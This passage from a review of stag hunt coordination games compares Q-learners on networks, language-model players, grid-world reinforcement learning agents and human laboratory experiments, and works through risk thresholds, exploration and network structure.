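The simplified inequality excludes games with T = P, such as the safe-hare game, because the noise near all stag then vanishes as exploration does. With a fixed exploration rate, the full condition covers both examples. At 10 percent it gives these values:

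| | Running game | Safe-hare game |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of stag when both prefer stag | 0.30 | 6 |
| Noise near all stag | 0.73 | 4.5 |
| Advantage divided by noise | 0.41 | 1.34 |
| Advantage of hare when both prefer hare | 0.60 | 12 |
| Noise near all hare | 1.61 | 19.5 |
| Advantage divided by noise | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Stag wins in both games, and by a wider margin in the safe-hare game. Under imitation, the safe-hare game was less favourable to stag because hare hunters at a border earned so much that others copied them. For reward learners, a fixed hare reward helps stag because hunting hare never gives an unexpectedly high reward that could lead a stag hunter to switch.

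More exploration weakens the result. Hare becomes the favoured action when learners explore more than about 14 percent of the time in the running game, or more than about 29 percent in the safe-hare game.

The derivation assumes that each batch contains several explored meetings and that the noise is weak, which limits how far it applies. Switches are extremely rare under these conditions. With 100 meetings per batch, 10 percent exploration and α = 0.1, the formula gives a wait of around 10⁶⁰ batches before play leaves all hare in the running game. Smaller batches produce switches in a reasonable time but make the formula less reliable.

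The learner also plays against an independent copy of its current policy. When it comes to prefer stag, its partner does too, whereas two learners with separate estimates would have to pass through a stage where one hunts stag and the other hare. In the running game, with α = 0.1 and 10 percent exploration, a hare hunter whose partner switches to stag needs about ten average batches before it prefers stag as well, and during that time the partner's failed hunts push it back towards hare. A stag hunter whose partner switches to hare follows after about four batches. Separate learners should therefore find it harder to reach stag and easier to lose it than the formula implies.

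### More neighbours, less noise

Geng and colleagues also placed 100 Q-learners on random regular networks with two, four or eight neighbours each. The payoffs were R = 8, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, all agents initially preferred hare, and the exploration rate was 10 percent. Over 100 runs, they tracked the share of agents that preferred stag.

The risk threshold in this game is only 1/7, so stag is risk-dominant. Allowing for exploration, a single neighbour who prefers stag is enough to make stag the better choice, whether an agent has two, four or eight neighbours. The main obstacle is therefore getting a first agent to switch from hare to stag.

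A learner with fewer neighbours has fewer meetings in each batch, so its estimates are noisier. Geng and colleagues conclude that this noise helps learners on sparse networks escape from defection. They describe the effect in a public goods game, where agents on sparser networks began to cooperate sooner. When agents imitate their neighbours, sparse networks help in another way, by letting cooperators cluster.

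Noise cannot fully explain any effect of degree in the stag hunt, because degree also changes the advantage of choosing stag. A single neighbour who prefers stag gives stag an average advantage of 2.5 per meeting if the learner has two neighbours, but only 0.14 if it has eight. Stag should therefore also spread faster on the sparser network once somebody has adopted it. Separating the two effects would require keeping the batch size fixed while changing the number of neighbours.

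### Learners who value the future

Their public goods game has more than one state, so patience matters. Agents play in groups of k. Each contribution costs 1, and the group's contributions are multiplied by 2.8 in a prosperous state or 1.2 in a degraded one, then shared equally. The chance that the prosperous state degrades equals the share of defectors, and recovery requires everyone to contribute. A single round is a social dilemma, not a stag hunt, because a contributor gets back less than 1 from its own contribution.

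A defector in the prosperous state saves 1 − 2.8/k now but raises the chance of degradation by 1/k. If γ is the weight a learner gives to the next round, the expected loss is γ(2.8 − 1.2)/k. In general, with multipliers r_A and r_B, full cooperation is stable if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With γ = 0.999, the limit is 4.4. In a group of four, defecting saves 0.30 and costs 0.40, but in a group of five it saves 0.44 and costs 0.32. In the simulations, learners cooperated in groups of three and did so less often as the groups grew. The limit depends on the size of each group and not on how many groups an agent belongs to. Universal defection is always stable too, so the learners still face a choice between two equilibria.

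The same reasoning applies to pairs who play a donation game whose benefit falls after any defection, a kind of game that Su and colleagues studied under imitation. Unconditional cooperation is stable for Q-learners if γ > c/(b_A − b_B), where γ is the weight a learner gives the next round, and b_A and b_B are the benefits in the good and bad states. The right-hand side is also the risk threshold of the stag hunt that describes Su and colleagues' model.

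If the game never changes but learners remember the previous round, they can sustain win-stay lose-shift when γ > c/(b − c). They can't sustain tit-for-tat, because a learner facing a tit-for-tat partner does best to always cooperate if γ exceeds c/b and to always defect otherwise, so it has no reason to keep copying its partner. The stag hunt between tit-for-tat and always-defect, which described repeated play among imitators, therefore doesn't carry over to these learners.

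In their separate paper on exploration, Geng and colleagues studied another two-state prisoner's dilemma, in which learners adjust their choice probabilities directly instead of always preferring the action with the higher estimate. A moderate amount of exploration removed the outcome in which both always defect, as long as the learners valued the future enough. Random cooperation kept the environment in its prosperous state more often, which raised the value of cooperating. The ordinary stag hunt has no such state to improve, and more exploration in the running game favours hare.

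### Prisoner's dilemmas on a lattice

Researchers have placed Q-learners on lattices to play public goods games and the prisoner's dilemma. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, simulated 2,500 learners playing the prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice and varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12. Each learner saw how many of its neighbours had cooperated in the previous round and kept separate estimates for each number. The payoffs were R = 1, S = −0.1, T = 1.1 and P = 0.

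Cooperation was highest with about three neighbours. With one neighbour, almost all cooperation came from random exploration. With twelve, a learner had to maintain 26 estimates and usually returned to defection after cooperating for a single round. Ku and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Large neighbourhoods also reduce cooperation when agents imitate each other, but they do so by breaking up compact groups of cooperators.

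On scale-free networks, cooperation peaked among players with four neighbours, and the hubs almost always defected. Hubs usually cooperate when players imitate successful neighbours, but Q-learners don't copy each other, so a hub has much less influence over the neighbours it depends on. If players learn from rewards, stag may therefore lose the advantage that hubs gave it in Santos and colleagues' simulations.

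In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) used learners who knew only their own last action and payoff. On a full lattice where each player had four neighbours, cooperation was low but never disappeared, even when the temptation to defect was strong. Imitators on the same kind of lattice soon stop cooperating. Emptying some sites raised cooperation further, although part of the increase came from isolated players, who earned nothing from either action and chose at random.

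These results are weak evidence about the stag hunt, because Mangold and colleagues set S equal to P. A learner whose neighbours all defect then earns the same whether it cooperates or defects, so it has little reason to abandon cooperation. In a stag hunt, cooperating with a defector earns it P − S less than defecting would.

### Language models as players

A language model can play a stag hunt from a written description of the payoffs, without learning them by trial and error. In *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), each player was a copy of LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model, instructed to act as one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Each player received its history with each partner, the partner's type and the share of its neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. It could choose a different action for each neighbour.

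Qiu's main experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, but a further test used a stag hunt with R = 5, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, so q* was 1/3. Fifty agents, each with about four neighbours, played it for 20 rounds on four networks.

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Links on which both hunted stag |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.09 | 59 percent |
| Small-world, 10 percent of links rewired | 0.34 | 56 percent |
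| Small-world, 50 percent of links rewired | 0.14 | 52 percent |
| Scale-free | 0.26 | 51 percent |

Qiu suggests that high clustering helped the regular network, but that network had the lowest clustering of the four. The differences between networks are small compared with the variation between runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the regular network's cooperation rate ranged from 48 to 65 percent across random seeds, although it had the highest rate with every seed.

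Qiu's agents coordinated on stag much more often on networks than in isolated pairs, although the reported cooperation rates look similar. The 53 percent rate for pairs counts individual choices, while the network figures count links on which both players cooperated. The average payoffs imply that both members of a pair hunted stag in only about a third of rounds.

The extra information in the agents' instructions is a likely reason. When Qiu removed the sentence about the neighbours' choices from the prisoner's dilemma instructions, cooperation fell from 37–48 percent to about 24 percent on every network, and the differences between networks nearly vanished. Removing the history with each partner made little difference to pairs. Without any personality instructions, pairs cooperated only 7 percent of the time. The agents mostly acted out a personality and responded to a report about their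 neighbours, with little sign that they learned from their own rewards.

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied which agents could observe which others, while all the agents played the same game together. Ten copies of another small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, played a group stag hunt for 20 rounds. Hunting hare always gave a payoff of 12. Hunting stag gave 20 if all ten did it and nothing otherwise. If the other nine choose independently, each must hunt stag with a probability of at least 94 percent for stag to match hare's expected payoff.

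Even so, the agents did well without seeing any individual's choices. Ilami and Heydari measured the group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less. It averaged 2,082 with no observation links and 2,408 when all agents could observe each other. Hunting stag together in every round would have earned about 2,566, and hunting hare in every round about 1,540. The number of links had no significant effect on the payoff, and neither did their arrangement across four networks with 40 links each.

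This is unsurprising given the rules of the experiment. After each round, every agent learned how many had hunted hare, which was all it needed to judge its chances. The instructions also told agents that coordinating on stag paid far more than hunting hare. Ilami and Heydari required all ten to join because the model coordinated too easily when fewer were enough. In a public goods game, by contrast, seeing more of the others' choices led agents to imitate low contributions, and the total payoff fell from 9,299 to 5,514.

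None of these studies tests a two-player stag hunt with q* above one half on a network, either with Q-learners or with language models. The thresholds were 1/3 and 1/7 in the Q-learning stag hunts and 1/3 in Qiu's. The studies also don't compare a clustered lattice with a random network of the same degree in a stag hunt, which is how Roca and colleagues found why some lattices help imitators. The running game on the eight-neighbour lattice would be a useful test for Q-learners, because their average rewards should make hare advance at a straight border, while Geng and colleagues' formula for a single pair favours stag.

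## Learning agents that move on a grid

In the Markov stag hunt, an agent has to walk across a grid to the stag and arrive when a partner does, whereas a player on a fixed network only has to choose to hunt stag. The game's state includes the positions of the agents and their prey. In the usual set-up, two agents move one square at a time on a small grid. It takes both agents to catch a stag, but one alone can take a plant or a hare. An agent that meets the stag alone is penalised or gets nothing. The agents learn from their own rewards, as the Q-learners on networks do, but they learn which step to take in each position.

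Most of these games have between two and eight agents, and any agent can walk to any other. No agent has fixed neighbours, so the results show the effect of position, not of topology. Moving also takes time here, whereas players in Ely's island model can move without penalty.

### How distance raises the threshold

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a result from any of the studies below, shows how distance matters. Suppose a stag is d steps further away than a hare, and a failed hunt pays nothing. As before, a reward that arrives one step later counts only γ times as much. If the partner comes with probability p, the stag is worth trying when

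p ≥ (hare / stag) / γᵈ.

If a hare is worth 2, a stag is worth 4 and both are equally close, the agent needs a 0.50 probability of catching the stag for hunting it to be worth as much as taking the hare. If the stag is four steps farther away and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the stag's value is multiplied by γ⁴ = 0.656 and the required probability rises to 0.76.

| Extra steps to the stag | Hare 2, stag 4, γ = 0.9 | Hare 2, stag 4, γ = 0.99 | Safe-hare game, γ = 0.9 |
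|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.53 | never |
| 7 | never | 0.54 | never |

"Never" means that the hare is better even if the partner is certain to come, so the game is no longer a stag hunt from that position. Distance has little effect on patient agents.

Being able to turn back lowers the threshold. If the agent finds nobody at the stag and returns to the hare, it gets the 2 points eight steps late, when they are worth 0.86. With four extra steps, the required probability then falls from 0.76 to 0.65. An agent that can watch its partner walk away can turn back sooner and loses less. If prey reappear after each catch, however, the agent also misses the hares it could have caught during a long trip. A stag that takes twice as long to catch as a hare and gives twice as many points is then no better than a hare,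 even with a reliable partner.

Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, gave language models these distances directly. On a 5 by 5 grid with one stag and two hares, a hare was worth 1 and a shared stag 5. In their example, the model's hunter and its partner were each two steps from a hare, but the hunter was five steps from the stag and the partner only one. With γ = 0.9, the formula above requires a probability of only 0.27. The example answer was stag, but it changed to hare when the prompt included "You are risk averse."

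Over 15 layouts, the choices of two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, agreed fairly well with those of game theory experts, scoring 0.60 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Thirty people with little knowledge of game theory scored 0.07. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose stag nearly every time, whatever the distances.

### Penalties and concern for the partner

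In 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents on three games, each on a 5 by 5 grid.

- **Markov Stag Hunt:** The grid holds one stag and two plants. A plant pays 1. Two agents who step on the stag together earn 5 each, but an agent who does so alone loses g points. The stag walks towards the nearest agent, though it can't catch one that keeps moving away.
- **Harvest:** Plants start young and later mature. A young plant pays 1 to the agent who picks it, and a mature one pays 2 to both agents. Waiting is therefore risky, because the other agent may pick the plant early.
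- **Escalation:** Both agents earn 1 when they step together onto a lit square, and then an adjacent square lights up. If one of them leaves the path, the game ends and the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak.

The agents started by acting at random and learned by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Greater risk led to less coordination in all three games. In Escalation the payoffs fell smoothly as the risk rose, because a pair can settle on a streak of any length. In the other two games, pairs tended to learn either to cooperate all the time or not at all.

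Agents have to discover the stag's value by accident, so whether they learn to cooperate depends on their chance of meeting at the stag as well as on the rewards. Early in training, the average reward for stepping on the stag is positive only if 5p exceeds g(1 − p), where p is the chance that the partner is there too and g is the penalty for being there alone. If the stag covers one of the 25 squares and the partner is equally likely to be anywhere, p is 4 percent, and the agent learns to stay away if the penalty is above 0.21. A stag that chases agents doesn't solve this problem, because the agent it reaches is usually alone. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away, the agents never learned to hunt it.

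They also tested agents that value their partner's reward. Such an agent gives weight α to the partner's reward and 1 − α to its own, which changes its risk threshold to

q* = [(P − S) − α(T − S)] / (R − T + P − S).

| Weight on the partner's reward | Running game | Safe-hare game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the running game, a lone stag hunter loses 0.65 but raises its partner's payoff from 0 to 0.65. An agent that weighs both rewards equally therefore loses nothing by hunting stag. In the safe-hare game, the partner gets 13 either way, so weighing both rewards equally only halves the threshold.

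In the matrix game, one such agent helped almost as much as two, because a partner does best to hunt stag once it learns that the other always does. On the grid, this held in Harvest but hardly at all in the Markov Stag Hunt. There the stag tends to catch one agent alone. That agent loses g and its partner gains nothing, so even an agent that cares about its partner learns to avoid the stag. If both agents care, each also has a reason to join the other at the stag, because doing so spares the other the penalty.

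Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the effect of network structure separately, with five agents that did not move. On a star, making only the central agent care about the others greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted stag. When all five agents were linked to each other, one such agent had little influence.

### The same prey, different outcomes

Weihs, Salvador and colleagues (2020) reproduced the Markov Stag Hunt in *AllenAct*, a software framework for training agents in simulated environments. They kept the 5 by 5 grid, the two plants and the chasing stag, which covered a two-by-two area, and used episodes of 45 steps. They trained agents with four values of the penalty g, using five random seeds. If the stag and a plant are equally close, one meeting has payoffs R = 5, T = P = 1 and S = −g, so q* is (1 + g)/(5 + g).

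| Penalty g | q* for one meeting | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | Hunt the stag |
| 1 | 0.33 | Hunt the stag |
| 2 | 0.43 | Hunt the stag |
| 3 | 0.50 | Take plants |

The switch happened somewhere between penalties of 2 and 3, close to where hare (here, the plants) becomes risk-dominant.

That match may be a coincidence, since other learners avoided the stag at a much lower threshold. Chatterji and Acar (2024) trained pairs of agents on a similar grid in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their average results fit a stag worth 5, a plant worth 1 and a penalty of 1, which give a q* of 0.33, but the agents took 18.7 plants per episode and almost no stags.

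Weihs and colleagues' agents saw the whole map, remembered earlier steps and shared most of their neural network, while Chatterji and Acar describe their setting as one of imperfect information. Sharing a network can't fully explain the difference in results, because Chatterji and Acar's agents also avoided the stag when groups of two to five shared a whole network. The cause remains unclear without an experiment that changes one feature at a time.

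Chatterji and Acar then added a "shield", a set of logical rules that makes unwanted actions less likely. A weak version pushed agents to cooperate only when both were near a stag, while a strong version pushed them to cooperate wherever they were.

| Rules | Plants | Stags | Failed lone hunts | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 14 |
| Only near a stag | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 68 |
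| Everywhere | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 387 |

The weak rules also raised the number of failed lone hunts, because agents became more willing to take the risk. The strong rules led to six times as many stags being caught as the weak ones. Getting two agents to walk to the stag was apparently harder than getting them to cooperate once there. In groups of five, the number of stags caught rose with the number of agents that followed the strong rules. The effect was largest when all agents shared one network, since the agents without rules then learned from those with rules.

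### Estimating a threshold from play

The threshold calculated from the prey values applies to a single meeting and does not account for the time agents spend walking. In the Weihs study, pairs that hunted stag earned 124.7 points per episode, and pairs that gathered plants earned 57.0. These must be totals for both agents, since one agent can pick at most 45 plants in a 45-step episode. Each hunter gets five times as much from a stag as from a plant, but the stag-hunting pairs earned only 2.2 times as much, because catching stags takes longer.

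Leibo and colleagues' averages over whole episodes account for this, but the Weihs results give only two of the four payoffs, R (about 62 per agent) and P (28.5). For a rough estimate, suppose that a plant gatherer earns 28.5 with any partner and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Then q* is 28.5/62, or 0.46. Penalties would raise this estimate, and it would be lower if a lone hunter gave up and gathered plants. The prey values alone, with no penalty, would give 0.20.

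The result also depends on where the agents start. *Fairness over Equality*, a 2026 paper on unequal agents, defines a sequential social dilemma as a game in which some states, though not necessarily all, produce a payoff matrix that meets the conditions for a dilemma. The same grid can therefore be a stag hunt from one starting position and not from another, as in the distance calculation above.

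For more than two agents, researchers replace the matrix with a Schelling diagram, which takes its name from the economist Thomas Schelling. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) defines its two lines: C(x) is the average return of a cooperator when x of the other agents cooperate, and D(x) is the average return of a defector in the same situation. With two agents, the diagram contains the ordinary matrix:

- C(1) = R
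- C(0) = S
- D(1) = T
- D(0) = P

In a stag hunt, the payoff for hunting hare, D, is higher than the payoff for hunting stag, C, when nobody else hunts stag, and lower when everyone else does. If both payoffs are plotted against the number of other stag hunters, the lines cross where stag becomes worthwhile. If the others choose independently, each hunting stag with probability q, the threshold is the value of q at which the averages of C and D are equal. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) points out that such diagrams also show a game's Nash equilibria. With n agents, all hare is an equilibrium if D(0) is at least C(0), and all stag is an equilibrium if C(n − 1) is at least D(n − 1).

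The diagram depends on how the researcher defines cooperators and defectors. *OpenSocialJax* used a language model for both, and told cooperators to care about the group and defectors to care only about their own score. These instructions suit games in which selfish agents defect, but in a stag hunt a selfish agent also hunts stag if it expects others to do so. A diagram for this game therefore needs cooperators that always hunt stag and defectors that always hunt hare.

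### More hunters than a stag needs

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, drew Schelling diagrams for a stag hunt with four agents and four hares. A hare was worth 1. A stag was worth 10, split equally among the agents who hunted it together, and catching it took at least two. Hunters left the grid with their prey. Going by the rewards alone, stag should be an easy choice. Two hunters get 5 each, so an agent needs only a 20 percent chance that another will join it. The chance is that high if each of the other three hunts stag with a probability of about 7 percent.

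Self-interested learners nevertheless mostly hunted hares when the grid held one stag, but learned to hunt stag when it held two. The diagrams suggest why. With one stag, a third or fourth stag hunter may arrive after the others have caught it and left, so having more stag hunters is not always an advantage. With two stags, a stag hunter's average return rises with the number of other stag hunters. The number of stags may not explain the whole difference, because the two-stag game also ended five steps after the first catch.

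Learners that shared their rewards did hunt stag in the one-stag game, but they earned less than agents that planned ahead. The planning agents watched how the others moved, estimated which prey each was heading for and chose their own route accordingly. Huang and colleagues suspect that some of the learners learned to let others do the hunting.

In one example, three planning agents stood two steps from a stag while a fourth stood alone in the opposite corner, near another stag. The three would have earned 3.33 each by hunting the nearby stag together. Instead, one of them crossed the grid to join the fourth, which had passed up a nearby hare, and all four earned 5. The agent that left faced a stag hunt of its own. If a failed trip pays nothing, leaving is worthwhile only if the fourth agent is at least two-thirds likely to wait.

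Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, varied how many hunters a stag requires. They used a 20 by 20 grid with three stags and 20 hares, and each agent could hunt only once per episode. A hare was worth 1, and each hunter's share of a stag was always worth 5. For hunting stag to match hunting hare on average, an agent therefore always needed a 20 percent chance that enough others would come. That chance is harder to reach when the stag requires more hunters. If the agent relies on particular partners who decide independently, each must come with a probability of 0.20 when the stag requires two hunters, 0.58 for four and 0.76 for seven.

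Some agents in the simulations headed for a stag whatever the others did, while the rest estimated the others' targets and pursued the prey with the highest expected reward. The effect of the committed hunters depended on the size of the hunting party.

| Hunters a stag requires | Effect of adding committed stag hunters |
|---|---|
| 2 | The group earns less |
| 3 or 4 | A few help, but too many hurt |
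| 5 or 6 | The group earns more with each addition |
| 7 or more | They help only above a critical number |

With two hunters per stag, flexible agents coordinate well enough, and committed ones merely make worse use of their time.

In Huang and colleagues' theory for a very large population, which ignores distance, everyone who can switch ends up hunting stag if the share of committed stag hunters exceeds q*. A smaller share reduces how far random fluctuations must push the population before it switches to stag. In the running game, the exponent in the expected waiting time is proportional to (0.65 − n)², where n is the share of committed stag hunters, so committing 20 percent of the population to stag more than halves the exponent. Committed hare hunters have the opposite effect, and a share above 35 percent rules out a switch to stag.

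In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026), a failed capture penalises the whole team. The main difficulty was working with unfamiliar teammates, whose behaviour the researchers did not control. The agents trained with a critic, a network that estimates future rewards. Agents with a joint critic earned higher rewards with all four types of unfamiliar teammate than those whose critic covered only the controlled agents, and the difference was statistically significant for three types.

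### Choosing a prey before meeting a partner

In some grid games, agents choose their prey before they meet. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presents a suite of tests for agents among unfamiliar partners. In its stag hunt, eight agents collect resources that represent stag or hare. When two agents meet, their resources determine their payoffs from a stag hunt matrix. A newcomer does best to match the other seven if they all play stag or all play hare.

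In other tests, partners start by playing stag but switch to hare for the rest of the episode if a partner plays hare against them once. A newcomer that tries hare even briefly can therefore turn stag players into hare players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) added partners that tolerate one play of hare, and a mixed group in which the newcomer should find the stag players and interact mainly with them. In that group, as in Skyrms and Pemantle's visiting model, choosing partners matters as much as choosing an action.

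*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design for two agents in its Dynamic Stag Hunt. On a 9 by 9 grid, hares lie next to the starting points and stags lie in the four corners. Agents can swap one resource for another and can see what their partner is carrying. When both carry something and stand next to each other, either can trigger the payoff, and both then return to a starting point. An episode lasts 75 steps, so they can meet several times. The payoffs are R = 4, S = 0 and T = P = 2, which makes q* one half. Neither action is therefore risk-dominant in the matrix game, although the paper describes hare as the risk-dominant choice.

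Agents that were neutral towards risk learned to hunt stag, as did those with mild risk aversion. Strongly risk-averse agents settled on hare. The paper's formula for risk aversion shows how this raises the threshold. An agent with risk aversion a values a gamble at −(1/a) times the logarithm of the average of e to the power of (−a × payoff). For a single meeting with these payoffs, stag is then worth choosing when

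q ≥ 1 / (1 + e⁻²ᵃ).

The threshold is 0.50 without risk aversion, 0.73 at a = 0.5 and 0.88 at a = 1.

Distance does not seem to explain the choice of hare. The stag-hunting pairs together earned about 60 points per episode and the hare-hunting pairs about 20. If nearly all of each pair's meetings were of one kind, the stag pairs met about seven or eight times and the hare pairs five, although the stags were further away. Gonzales and colleagues trained each type of agent with a single random seed, so small differences between types mean little.

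They also tested what happens when a trained agent's partner sometimes ignores its training and repeats one fixed action, such as moving in the same direction. The return of stag-hunting agents fell sharply as the partner did this more often, while strongly risk-averse agents, which hunted hare, kept most of their return.

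## Experiments with people on circles, lattices and networks

Economists began testing these theories on people in the 1990s. In a typical experiment, 8 to 20 students sit at separate computers, play the same game with the same neighbours for 20 to 80 rounds and earn cash in proportion to their points. In many of these games T is slightly below P, so a hare hunter earns a little less when the partner hunts stag than when both hunt hare, but the formula for q* still applies.

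### Pairs of strangers

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from eight earlier experiments without networks, in which 970 people played two-person stag hunts with changing partners and no chance to talk. In the two games with a q* of 1/3, most people were hunting stag by the eighth round. In games with q* between 0.5 and 0.9, the share hunting stag ranged from 0 to 90 percent, depending on the game and the experiment.

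Most of the earlier games had a q* between 0.67 and 0.80, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range of values. Each person played 16 stag hunts in parallel for 15 rounds, with a new stranger each round. R was always 90 and P was always 60. The table shows eight of the games.

| T | S | q* | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84 percent | 97 percent |
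| 45 | 30 | 0.40 | 74 percent | 80 percent |
| 25 | 10 | 0.43 | 63 percent | 57 percent |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59 percent | 40 percent |
| 65 | 30 | 0.55 | 56 percent | 36 percent |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47 percent | 20 percent |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60 percent | 50 percent |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40 percent | 9 percent |

People hunted stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to hunt stag. Stag is risk-dominant at q* = 0.47, yet it ended up less common there than at q* = 0.80. This may be because a lone stag hunter in the q* = 0.80 game loses only 20 points and raises the partner's payoff by 25, so even mild concern for the partner greatly lowers the threshold. Groups also differed at the same q*. At q* = 0.43, stag exceeded 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another.

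Dal Bó and colleagues also gave a separate group only the game with q* = 0.62. Stag hunting in this group rose with experience to high levels, whereas it had fallen to 20 percent among people who played 16 games at once. Paying people in lottery tickets, which is meant to remove the effect of risk aversion, made almost no difference.

In the earlier experiments with q* = 0.80, people chose stag more often when the same pair could expect to meet more times. This is relevant to networks, where people meet the same neighbours in every round. The number of partners also matters. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) discusses a game in which hunting stag pays 2 if everyone joins and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare pays 1. People mostly join in small groups but not in large ones, where each hunter has to be surer that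 each of the others will join.

### Closed groups and circles

The first experiment on local interaction, reported in *Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998), gave every player two partners. Some played in closed groups of three, where a player's partners also played each other. Others played on a circle of eight, where each partner also played a neighbour further along the circle. The closed groups quickly settled on stag, while players on the circle eventually settled on hare.

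Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, compared these results with four new treatments. The underlying payoffs were R = 90, S = 10, T = 60 and P = 80, so q* = 0.7. Eight separate groups played each treatment for 20 rounds. After each round, players learned how many of their neighbours had chosen each action, but not which neighbours had chosen it or what those neighbours had earned.

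In the 1998 experiment, a player received the lower of the payoffs from the two meetings, while players in the newer treatments received the average. The 1998 rule makes stag riskier, because a single neighbour hunting hare cuts a stag hunter's payoff from 90 to 10. If the neighbours choose independently, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80.

| Arrangement | Payoff | Stag, round 1 | Stag, all 20 rounds | Groups ever at all stag | Groups ever at all hare |
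|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group of 3 | Lowest | 71 percent | 85 percent | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Circle of 8, 2 neighbours | Lowest | 53 percent | 25 percent | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Closed group of 3 | Average | 75 percent | 88 percent | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Circle of 8, 2 neighbours | Average | 69 percent | 72 percent | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Circle of 16, 4 neighbours | Average | 53 percent | 66 percent | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
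| Lattice of 16, 4 neighbours | Average | 49 percent | 39 percent | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Players on the circle hunted stag much less than those in the closed group when they received the lowest payoff. When they received the average, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The original result is also weaker than the usual summary suggests. The detailed results of the 2000 paper show that all eight circles reached all hare at some point, but only four were there at the end. The paper's introduction has all eight ending at hare.

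Best response doesn't explain the contrast between the two circles. Under either payoff rule, a player with two neighbours does best by hunting stag only if both neighbours do, so two adjacent hare hunters should turn a circle of eight to all hare in three rounds, as on Ellison's ring. But five of the eight average-payoff circles reached all stag, and four of those five stayed there.

### Why hare didn't sweep round the circle

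The records of individual choices help explain this. Where a run of stag hunters meets a run of hare hunters, the player on each side of the border has one neighbour of each kind. Berninghaus and colleagues report how often these players hunted hare, separately for those who had hunted stag and those who had hunted hare in the previous round. Their figures give the following chances of switching in a single round.

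| | Stag hunter switches to hare | Hare hunter switches to stag |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 100 percent | 0 percent |
| Circle, lowest payoff | 35 percent | 13 percent |
| Circle, average payoff | 20 percent | 18 percent |

On the average-payoff circle, the border was almost as likely to move one way as the other, while under the lowest-payoff rule it moved mostly towards hare. This fits the different outcomes, although the figures pool all players and rounds. Some of this apparent habit may be personality, because cautious people are more likely to be hare hunters already and to remain so.

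People responded to their neighbours' choices. On the average-payoff circle, 89 percent of players hunted hare after a round in which both neighbours had done so, compared with 4 percent after a round in which neither had. Players departed often from best response only when one neighbour had hunted hare and the other stag, and these departures became less common with time. In that situation, they hunted hare 40 percent of the time in the first ten rounds and 60 percent in the last ten.

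Persisting with stag can be sensible when the neighbours are fixed. In this game, a stag hunter with one hare neighbour earns 50 instead of the 70 from hare. But if persistence keeps the circle on stag, everyone earns 90 per round instead of 80, so a loss of 20 is recovered within two rounds. This incentive weakens as the last round approaches, which is consistent with the shift towards best response. In an earlier experiment, Berninghaus and Ehrhart found that groups who play more rounds are more likely to coordinate on the payoff-dominant outcome.

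A second experiment, reported by Boun My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2006) in *Structure d'interactions et problème de coordination*, varied the threshold. The 192 students played 50 rounds in groups of eight, with one partner in each round. In half of the sessions the partner could be anyone in the group, and in the rest it was one of the student's two neighbours on a circle. The table shows how many groups ended with at least seven of the eight players hunting stag.

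| R, S, T, P | q* | Whole group | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 25, 30 | 0.54 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 50, 0, 30, 40 | 0.67 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 45, 0, 35, 40 | 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

On the circle, best response predicts hare in all three rows. But stag survived at the lowest threshold and disappeared from most circles only at the highest. Two circles that started with one hare hunter ended with none. The circle had a slight disadvantage at the two higher thresholds, but with four groups in each cell the differences were not statistically significant. Circles also took longer to settle on average, although Ellison's theory predicts they should settle faster.

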